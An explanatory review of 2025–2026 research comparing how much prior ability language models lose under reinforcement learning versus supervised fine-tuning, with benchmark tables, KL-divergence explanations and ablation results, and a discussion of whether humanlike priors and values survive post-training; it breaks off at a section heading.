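# Forgetting and retention of prior behavior under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

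## What fine-tuning changes, and why retention bears on human priors

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large collection of mostly human writing. They then train it further on much less material so that it follows instructions, solves problems or acts as an assistant. This further training, called fine-tuning, adds abilities but can also take them away. For example, a model that has just learned to solve arithmetic puzzles may answer general-knowledge questions worse than before. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that the size of the loss depends on the method. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own graded attempts, appears to preserve more of the old ability than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on examples from elsewhere.

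Retention is useful to anyone who wants to update a model without rebuilding it. It also bears on how humanlike the finished model is. Pretraining text comes mostly from people, and the model learns from it habits of language, reasoning and perhaps valuing things. If later training leaves most of the model as it was, those habits might stay too. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the studies measured, so the terms need care.

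### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). It produces a whole response by repeating this step. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that come next in books, code and web pages more probable.

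*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the next tokens correctly requires a grasp of multiplication. Predicting how an argument on a web forum continues requires some model of the people arguing, including their goals, temperaments and ways of writing. Researchers call a model trained only to predict the next token a base model.

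Researchers write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x, and they call the model, seen this way, a policy. The policy before fine-tuning is π0. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with ready-made responses and minimizes the loss

−E[log π(y|x)], averaged over outside examples (x, y).

A response adds almost nothing to this loss if the model already gives it a high probability, and a lot if the probability is low. Training therefore raises the probability of the given responses, regardless of what the model would have written itself. People or other models can write these examples. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) used only correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the ones being trained.

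Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own attempts. In the version that matters most here the reward is checkable: a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, called this the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. The loss looks much like the previous one,

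−E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], averaged over responses y that the model itself samples.

The new factor A(x,y), the advantage, measures how good a response was compared with others to the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it, so wrong answers affect training, unlike in SFT. Setting A to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones turns the method into SFT on the model's own correct answers.

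Most of the studies compute A with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to one prompt from the current model and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is A, so training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

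Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 347 × 28 and two reach the correct answer, 9,716. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. GRPO with a checkable reward can therefore only reinforce answers that the model already reaches some of the time.

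Training data are on-policy when they come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source or an older version of the same model. Chen and colleagues tested a variant they call Self-SFT, in which the starting model writes responses and SFT trains on the correct ones. These data are on-policy only at the first step, because the model's weights then change while the data stay fixed. RL avoids this by sampling new responses from the current model throughout training.

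### What counts as forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it as "catastrophic interference" in neural networks, which were then called connectionist networks. Later known as catastrophic forgetting, it can occur when a network learns tasks in sequence. The network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, so changing them for a new task can worsen its performance on an old one.

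Chen and colleagues measure learning and forgetting with two numbers. The gain is the model's accuracy on the new task after training minus its accuracy before. The drop is the accuracy lost on other tasks, averaged over those tasks. A model that goes from 40% to 70% on the new task, from 60% to 55% on a second and from 50% to 49% on a third has a gain of 30 points and a drop of 3. Because the drop is an average, an improvement on one old task can hide a loss on another. Comparing methods requires both numbers, since a method that barely trains the model will also have a small drop.

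The results then depend on which other tasks the researchers pick. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested their language models on six standard benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Chen and colleagues trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and tested on whichever of these they had not trained on. They also tested on competition mathematics and two safety datasets, the latter because earlier work had found that fine-tuning often erodes safety behavior. All of these tests except those for truthfulness and safety measure skill or knowledge.

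*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting more strictly, as a change in the model's outputs on the kind of data it saw before. By this definition, a model can forget without scoring lower on any benchmark, for instance if it still answers correctly but in a different tone, or if it starts recommending different things when a question has no correct answer. The accuracy definition is probably adequate for someone who cares about skills, but it is inadequate for someone who cares about character.

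The starting model also matters when measuring retention, because it may be a base model or one that its developers have already tuned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues started their language experiments from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models of the Llama and Qwen families. The behavior that instruction-tuned models retain comes partly from human text and partly from the earlier tuning.

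### Distance from the starting model

Benchmarks sample a few abilities. A more general measure asks how far the whole distribution of responses has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order of P and Q matters because the average is taken only over responses from P.

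Take a prompt with one right and one wrong answer. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and training brings the right answer to 99%. Averaging over the starting model's responses gives

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats,

and averaging over the trained model's responses gives

KL(π‖π0) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The first quantity is the base-to-tuned KL and the second is the tuned-to-base KL. The first is larger because the starting model gave the wrong answer half the time, and training made that answer fifty times rarer. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases the base-to-tuned KL to 2.76, while the tuned-to-base KL only reaches 0.69, close to its ceiling of ln 2. Responses that training has nearly eliminated therefore strongly affect the base-to-tuned KL but barely affect the tuned-to-base KL. Some of the distance in either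 direction comes from the learning itself, since a model must change its distribution to stop making errors.

Most authors speak of "forward" and "reverse" KL, and they do not mean the same things by it.

| Source | What "forward KL" refers to | What the authors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(π0‖π), on prompts from the new task | Predicting how much a model has forgotten |
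| Chen and colleagues | KL(π*‖π), where π* is the target policy | Describing what SFT minimizes |
| Marek and colleagues | KL(π0‖π), on text like the earlier training data | A penalty that holds old outputs in place |

Shenfeld and colleagues use "reverse KL" to mean KL(π‖π0), while Chen and colleagues use it to mean KL(π‖π*). RL minimizes the latter when its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π0. The target π* is then the starting model with its probabilities shifted toward rewarded responses, so π0 affects this KL only through π*.

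Shenfeld and colleagues' findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' because the two teams apply forward KL to different things. Shenfeld and colleagues associate a small forward KL between the starting model and the tuned model with little forgetting. Chen and colleagues associate training that minimizes forward KL to its target with more forgetting. Using "base-to-tuned" and "tuned-to-base" for distances from the starting model, and "forward-KL objective" and "reverse-KL objective" for training goals, avoids the confusion.

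### The argument from retention to human priors

The tendencies in language, reasoning and values that a model takes from pretraining on human text make up its human prior. The argument that this prior survives RL has a simple form:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model humanlike tendencies.
2. RL starts from that model and disturbs it little.
3. So the humanlike tendencies survive RL.

The forgetting studies bear on the second step. Shenfeld and colleagues do not take the third, as their interest is in models that can keep learning after release. The idea behind the second step is older than these experiments. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on recent training methods in the RLHF Book, updates Yann LeCun's 2016 cake metaphor: learning from internet text is the bulk of the cake, SFT is the icing and RL is the cherry on top. The lecture notes add that RL may take up a larger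 share of the computing than the cherry suggests for models that act as agents.

Marks and colleagues come closest to asserting the whole chain. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many humanlike characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behavior and internals, and they draw partly on a common view among developers that post-training mainly elicits what a model could already do. They write that whether this view is true is "very poorly understood" and think it may hold less well as post-training grows. Fiora, who also defends the chain, predicts in a comment on the post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* that the motivations and quirks that post-training strengthens will mostly persist even as a model becomes superintelligent.

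On the other side, Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that a model gets some niceness from imitating people and that further RL dilutes it. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short LessWrong post, goes further, arguing that weak RL may look like a choice among existing characters, but that this picture "completely breaks" under strong RL.

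Byrnes roughly estimates that RL might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into a model, even if it used half of the compute. He still expects RL to wear the model's niceness away. A reader of his post suggested that such a small change might matter a great deal because facts about the world take up a lot of information, while the goals and dispositions that determine whether a model is safe may take up very little. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too. For example, a base model will continue "I'm cold" with putting on a coat, and once the model can use tools, that kind of expectation can become an action.

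If the reader is right about how little information goals occupy, a model's values could change with only a small KL divergence or a small drop on benchmarks. If Byrnes is right about dilution, we can't infer much from a short run about one many times longer. We therefore need evidence on whether a model retains its values under RL, or only its skills and knowledge, and whether that retention lasts through long training runs.

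## Controlled comparisons of forgetting

Researchers compare the two methods directly by training copies of one model on the same task, some with RL and others with SFT, and testing all of them on tasks outside the training. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and in nearly all of their comparisons the SFT copies lost more of the model's old ability, often by a wide margin. It is less clear whether RL causes any loss. The earlier studies found almost none, but an October 2026 study of larger models found losses that depend on the model and the task.

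A fair comparison is harder than it sounds, because badly chosen settings can make either method look destructive.

### Comparing the best trade-offs

Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this problem by training dozens of models under different settings and comparing the best results each method could reach. The settings included the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

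Their tool is the Pareto frontier. Suppose that three SFT runs end with the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

- Run A: 60% on the new task, 58% on the old ones
- Run B: 70% on the new task, 50% on the old ones
- Run C: 65% on the new task, 48% on the old ones

Run B beats run C on both old-task and new-task accuracy, so C is not on the frontier. Runs A and B are, because moving from one to the other improves one score only by worsening the other. Drawing the same frontier for RL allows a comparison with SFT at equal new-task accuracy. If RL keeps 57% on the old tasks when it reaches 70% on the new one, it beats SFT by seven points on the old tasks. A poor learning rate can't decide the result, provided that the researchers also tried a better one.

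Shenfeld and colleagues list settings that allow up to 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so the search probably didn't favor RL. They kept the runs within two accuracy points of each frontier and fitted a curve through them.

Their three language tasks were math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, in which the model must write a correct call to an external program. RL used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. SFT needed complete worked answers, which the math dataset lacked, so the team sampled up to 16 answers to each problem from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right result. This covered 96% of the problems. They did the same for the chemistry questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

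On all three tasks, the RL models' scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat as their accuracy on the new task rose, while the SFT models' scores fell. The difference was largest in math, where even a small gain from SFT came with a steep drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old ability at modest levels of new-task accuracy, then lost it quickly as accuracy rose further.

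The team found the same pattern in a simulated robot. They trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For SFT, the model imitated another robot model's successful attempts, ten for each of 100 starting positions of the can. For RL, it practiced from the same positions and received a reward when it succeeded, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO. Because the result holds for both text and robot control, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of language benchmarks.

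### The size of the gap

Chen and colleagues covered more models and published exact scores, but they did not draw frontiers. They trained each of their four models on IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) or Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers). Each run made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. They give one learning rate per model size, not separate rates for SFT and RL. The table shows the results for their two larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other tasks improved slightly.

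| Starting model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

After SFT on MMLU, the Llama model scored 11.1 points higher on MMLU but an average of 38.5 points lower on the other tasks. GRPO improved its MMLU score more and did not lower its average on the other tasks. Across all twelve combinations of model and task, including those with the two smaller models, the largest drop after GRPO was 3.4 points, for the Llama model trained on IFEval, and the smallest drop after SFT was 5.6 points, for the Qwen model trained on the same task.

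The IFEval rows are the weakest evidence, because SFT improved both models by about seven points more than GRPO did. The extra learning could account for some of the extra forgetting, particularly for Qwen, where the gap in forgetting is only 5.4 points. It can't explain the Countdown results, where SFT produced far less learning than GRPO and far more forgetting.

Self-SFT, which trains on the starting model's own correct answers, still caused much more forgetting than RL at a similar gain on the new task. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on another model's answers, and 0.3 with GRPO.

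Chen and colleagues also measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. Qwen 2.5 7B won 36.5% of the time before training, 34.6% after RL and 0.4% after SFT.

After two passes over 10,000 arithmetic puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter model more likely came to treat every prompt as a puzzle than lost its knowledge of how to hold a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining can restore lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mix a real loss of ability with superficial effects such as a format mismatch. A drop in accuracy therefore measures what a model does by default, and the model may still be capable of more. The difference may not matter to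 someone using the model, but it matters for judging how much of the original model remains.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied large multimodal models, which handle inputs such as images as well as text. Continual post-training teaches a model new tasks over time while trying to preserve its existing abilities. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both report that Lai's team, working concurrently, also found less forgetting under RL. Lai's team attributes this to how the algorithm weights good and bad answers, while the other two groups attribute it to training on the model's own current responses. In a warning that applies to all of this work, Lai and colleagues note that a method that preserves a model's behavior can also preserve its biases and unsafe abilities.

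*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that SFT can cause forgetting, reporting an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. This forgetting can also make a model fail tasks that use the new skill. One of the paper's tests adds a condition to math problems, such as answering only in lowercase letters, so a model that has learned the math but forgotten how to follow instructions fails the question.

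### Where RL loses abilities too

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report less clear-cut results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and an instruction-tuned model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, for 200 steps on 48,000 math problems. The problems came from a 2025 study by Huan and colleagues, who had found that RL transfers more broadly than SFT and retains more. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by SFT on 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

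They then tested each model on four math benchmarks and 14 others. The table gives part of the results as scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
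| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

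RL on identical math problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on eight of the 14 outside benchmarks. Qwen became better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. Qwen's scores fell on six of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma's on ten. Some of Gemma's losses are only about a point, which may be noise, but it lost 8.4 points on MC-TACO. Qwen lost six to eight points on instruction following, tool use, spotting false answers and both safety tests.

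Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting would detect none of this. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the Qwen RL model improved by 3.4 points and the Gemma RL model by 0.9, so for both the average drop in score is negative. Much of the improvement comes from CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, on which Qwen rose from 11.8 to 53.6 and Gemma from 52.3 to 78.6. Without CoQA, Qwen gained 0.5 points on average and Gemma lost 1.1, because each model's gains and losses on different tasks nearly canceled out.

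Average losses on the same measure were far larger under SFT, at 16.0 points for Qwen and 26.0 for Gemma. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore agree with the earlier finding that SFT forgets more, but they also show that RL causes some forgetting.

Individual answers show two kinds of error in the RL model. One tool-use prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model wrote the one correct call and stopped. The RL model wrote the same call but then simulated further interaction and repeated its calls, so the grader marked it wrong. It could still call the tool correctly but no longer stopped afterward. A HaluEval item supplied an answer about which of two magazines started first, along with background text that settled the question, and asked whether the answer was false. The original model correctly said yes and the RL model said no. Both replies had the right form,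 so the model's judgment had changed.

Answer format probably explains even more of the SFT results. Both SFT models scored 0.0 on HaluEval, which accepts only "Yes" or "No". Random "Yes" or "No" answers would get some questions right, so the zeros suggest that the models no longer answered in the accepted format.

Two of the 14 benchmarks avoid this problem because they don't require the model to write anything. On MC-TACO and HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare questions, the graders check which of the given answers the model finds most probable. Here the gap between the methods almost disappears:

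- On MC-TACO, the Qwen model scored 66.7 after SFT and 63.5 after RL, and the Gemma model scored 67.4 and 68.1.
- On HEAD-QA, Qwen scored 36.4 after SFT and 37.0 after RL, and Gemma scored 34.3 and 38.7.

Results on two benchmarks are not conclusive, but they suggest that much of what a model loses in SFT is the habit of answering in the expected way, and that the knowledge behind those answers often remains.

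SFT even outperformed RL on some tasks outside the training domain. On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen SFT model scored 56.1, compared with 47.3 for the RL model trained on math and 49.7 for another RL model that also trained on 5,000 coding problems. Qwen also learned more math from SFT, scoring 63.0 on AIME 2024 compared with 33.1 after RL on math alone. This is probably because the SFT solutions came from a stronger model and showed methods that Qwen rarely found by itself. The SFT and RL models therefore differ in how much they learned, and some of the heavier forgetting under SFT may come from learning more, as with the IFEval results of Chen and colleagues.

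### How much the learning rate explains

Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for RL and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, which is fifty times higher. If a high learning rate causes forgetting by itself, their comparison can't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the method.

There is good evidence that the learning rate affects how much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on a dataset of assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates, and tested each on six tasks of general ability. Every run lost some ability. Among runs that had reached the same training loss, and so had fitted the new data equally well, those with higher learning rates had lost more.

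Rofin and colleagues explain this by following the model through its first hundred updates. Doubling the size of an update roughly doubled the drift in the model's internal activations but less than doubled the reduction in loss. Larger updates therefore cause more drift for the same amount of learning, and the extra drift accumulates. Rofin and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT doesn't always hurt general capabilities*, had already found that lower learning rates partly prevent forgetting.

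Chen and colleagues tested whether SFT could match RL at a lower learning rate by reducing the rate for Self-SFT from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The models forgot less, but they didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even when trained for ten epochs instead of two. Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT, unlike RL, has to trade learning against forgetting.

Chen and colleagues' test of the lower learning rate may have been too short. Marek and colleagues pretrained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all had reached the same loss. Lower rates again reduced forgetting, though with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to it, so a tenth of the rate took ten times as many steps. If the same rule held for Chen and colleagues' models, the lower rate would have needed about twenty epochs to match two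 at the higher rate, but they stopped at ten. The rule may not hold for larger models, and twenty passes over the same examples could cause overfitting. Still, their experiment does not show whether a longer SFT run at the lower rate would have caught up.

However, the learning rate probably does not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their 7B and 8B models, lower than the "small" rate in the Self-SFT test, and the Llama model still lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and RL rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ on their language tasks. The ranges overlap, but the SFT frontier stayed well below the RL one. They didn't try SFT rates below 10⁻⁵ with many more epochs, where Marek and colleagues' results suggest SFT would do best.

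### Who wrote the answers, and how large the model is

SFT results also depend on the example answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was worst in math, where a 3-billion-parameter model had to imitate the answers of a much larger reasoning model. This fits the idea that training on answers unlike the model's own causes more forgetting, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

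Cheng and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why SFT hurt Gemma more than Qwen. The training solutions came from a Qwen model, so they may have been closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written itself. After SFT, Gemma scored lower on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen scored lower on ten.

Chen and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. Their SFT answers came from a Llama model, so the Llama models should have forgotten less than the Qwen ones. But the Llama models forgot more in five of the six comparisons between models of similar size. Model family is at best a crude sign of how similar two models' answers are, and other differences between the starting models may matter more.

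The subject of the training data does not predict how much a model forgets. *CapTrack* (2026) compared forgetting after training on legal data with forgetting after training on Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions. Tulu 3 caused slightly more forgetting in math and reasoning, but less in handling reworded prompts. The paper attributes forgetting to properties of the data that are more specific than its domain.

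All of these comparisons use SFT without any protection for old abilities. Marek and colleagues added protection by having the model generate text resembling its pretraining data, then penalizing it during fine-tuning for changing its predictions on that text. When they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, ordinary SFT lowered its average score on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and the penalty almost eliminated that drop. SFT can cause less forgetting than it did in the comparisons with RL, but this takes extra work that RL mostly seems not to need.

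The size of the models tested is a further reason for caution. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues up to 14 billion. Marek and colleagues found that a model forgets more when pretraining has nearly used up its capacity to store information, because it then has to overwrite old information to learn anything new. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, so SFT might do less damage as models grow. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating SFT on the chemistry task with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started from higher scores, but all three lost a substantial part of their old ability when trained to high accuracy on the new task.

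The RL runs were also short. Chen and colleagues' MMLU training used about 120,000 sampled responses (12,000 prompts, five responses each, two passes), while Cheng and colleagues, who found clear losses under RL, sampled about 1.6 million. This comparison doesn't establish that longer training caused the losses, because Cheng and colleagues also used a raw pretrained Qwen model and different benchmarks, and they reported each benchmark separately where Chen and colleagues averaged. Testing whether forgetting increases as RL continues requires following the same model through a much longer run.

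## Experiments on the cause: the model's own outputs and distance from the starting model

Controlled comparisons show that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but they can't show why, because GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in several ways at once. GRPO trains on answers the current model has just written, lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones, weights each answer by its advantage, and often adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. To find out which differences matter, researchers have run ablation experiments, which remove or swap them one at a time.

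The results mostly suggest that forgetting depends on the training data. Models forget little when they train on their own recent answers, even with the same loss as in SFT. The reason is less clear. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that such data keep the model close to its starting point, and that its distance from that point determines how much it forgets. Their evidence is strong for a small image classifier and weaker for language models.

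### Taking reinforcement learning apart

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods that differ in where the answers come from and whether wrong answers play a part.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE weights correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled again at every step. SimPO trains on pairs of a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect answer y⁻, with the loss

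−log σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − 1),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one. The team took the correct answers from the SFT data and sampled the incorrect ones from an outside model. They chose SimPO because simply pushing down the probability of wrong answers made training unstable.

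They ran all four methods on the chemistry questions and compared the trade-offs between learning and forgetting. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT, so training on the current model's answers made a much larger difference than learning from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. However, the experiment covers only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model. It also can't separate the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of using answers newly generated as training proceeds, because the on-policy answers are both.

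Chen and colleagues also removed other parts of GRPO, including the KL penalty. Their four models showed a similar balance of gain and drop with and without the penalty in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. This agrees with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose RL runs on language models had no KL penalty.

They also replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which does not compare an answer with others in its group. With a reward of 1 or 0, this again means training on the model's own correct answers. The models learned less this way. On Countdown, the larger Llama model gained 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 under GRPO. REINFORCE and SFT are therefore best compared where they taught about the same amount. The larger Qwen model gained 11.9 points on Countdown with REINFORCE and 10.4 with SFT, but its average on other tasks stayed flat after REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 points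 after SFT.

IFEval is again the exception for Llama. The larger Llama model made similar gains with both methods, but it lost 7.7 points on other tasks after REINFORCE and only 3.4 after GRPO. The advantage estimate may have protected some of the old abilities here.

### The case for the advantage estimate

Lai's team gives the advantage a larger role. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven image-question tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO.

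They agree that the KL penalty is not the main cause. Average accuracy on the seven tasks ended at 59.5% without it and 60.0% with it. But training without the penalty became unstable on the later tasks, and the team had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The resulting model also did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2, compared with 86.6 for the starting model and 88.5 for the model trained with the penalty.

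Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's low forgetting to the zero advantages it assigns when all answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Prompts that the model always solves or never solves therefore don't disturb the model. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model toward the given answer every time, even when the problem is far too hard for it.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They sorted prompts by whether the starting model could solve them at least once, then trained on each group. Accuracy rose steadily on the solvable prompts, but rose and then declined on the others. They tracked learning and did not measure what happened to old abilities. They describe their explanation as "empirically motivated instead of formally proven".

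The filter also didn't fully work in their own experiments, because a tenth of the reward was for correct formatting. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong but six have the right format, six rewards are 0.1 and two are 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if six answers were correct and two wrong. A prompt that the model can't solve can therefore still change the weights as strongly as one that it can.

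When the team removed the unsolvable prompts before training, forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although according to the team's explanation these prompts should have contributed very little. They note that some of these prompts would have become solvable later in training.

Both Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues present their results as evidence against this explanation. They do show that the group comparison in GRPO is not necessary. However, updates can be selective without it. For a model's own answers, a basic identity holds:

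Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The left side is the average push on the model's parameters if training raised the probability of every answer the model gives, in proportion to how often it gives each one. These pushes cancel out because probabilities must add up to 1. So if the model solves a prompt every time, 1–0 REINFORCE causes no change on average, even though every answer has a weight of 1. If the model never solves the prompt, there is also no change, because every weight is 0. The pushes do not cancel for answers from another model, because those answers do not occur with the model's own frequencies.

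Selective updating may therefore be part of the explanation, with on-policy data as its source. The June 2026 revision of Lai and colleagues' paper makes a similar claim, describing selective updating as inherent to policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and GRPO. Models trained with RLOO and ReMax, two other policy gradient methods that calculate the advantage differently, also forgot less than models trained with SFT in their tests, with average falls of 2.1 and 3.8 points compared with 10.4. *Taming the Implicit* (2026), which studies RL on a series of multimodal tasks, lists the two explanations as separate lines of work, but they are compatible.

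### How fresh the answers must be

Self-SFT trains on correct answers from the starting model, yet it caused severe forgetting, so training on a model's own answers is not enough to prevent it. Chen and colleagues therefore used Iterative-SFT to test whether the age of the answers matters. At the start of each epoch, the current model generates new answers, and the correct ones become the training data for that epoch. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss.

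They tested this by training Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on IFEval and on MMLU until each model matched the accuracy that SFT had reached on the new task. Iterative-SFT equaled or exceeded that accuracy with little or no forgetting, while Self-SFT and SFT on another model's answers both caused a lot of forgetting.

In another test, they saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them as SFT data. The model trained on them gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. This data was never fully on-policy for the new model, but it included answers from each stage of a similar model's training.

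The identity above suggests why training on old answers is harmful. When a model trains on fresh samples, an answer that has become common appears more often, and the updates to its probability increasingly cancel out. With a fixed dataset, the updates don't cancel out in this way, so training keeps raising the probability of the same few answers after the model has learned what it can from them. This lowers the probability of everything else the model might write. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

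RL itself does not explain why old abilities are retained. Iterative-SFT retains them without an advantage or negative examples, while SimPO forgets them even though it learns from wrong answers, as GRPO does. An RL algorithm that reuses old answers or learns from other models' answers might also lose the protection. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they did not study RL on off-policy data, though it is popular. Developers of released models that use RL may first use SFT on fixed examples, and the retention results for RL don't apply to that stage.

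### ParityMNIST and the proposed law

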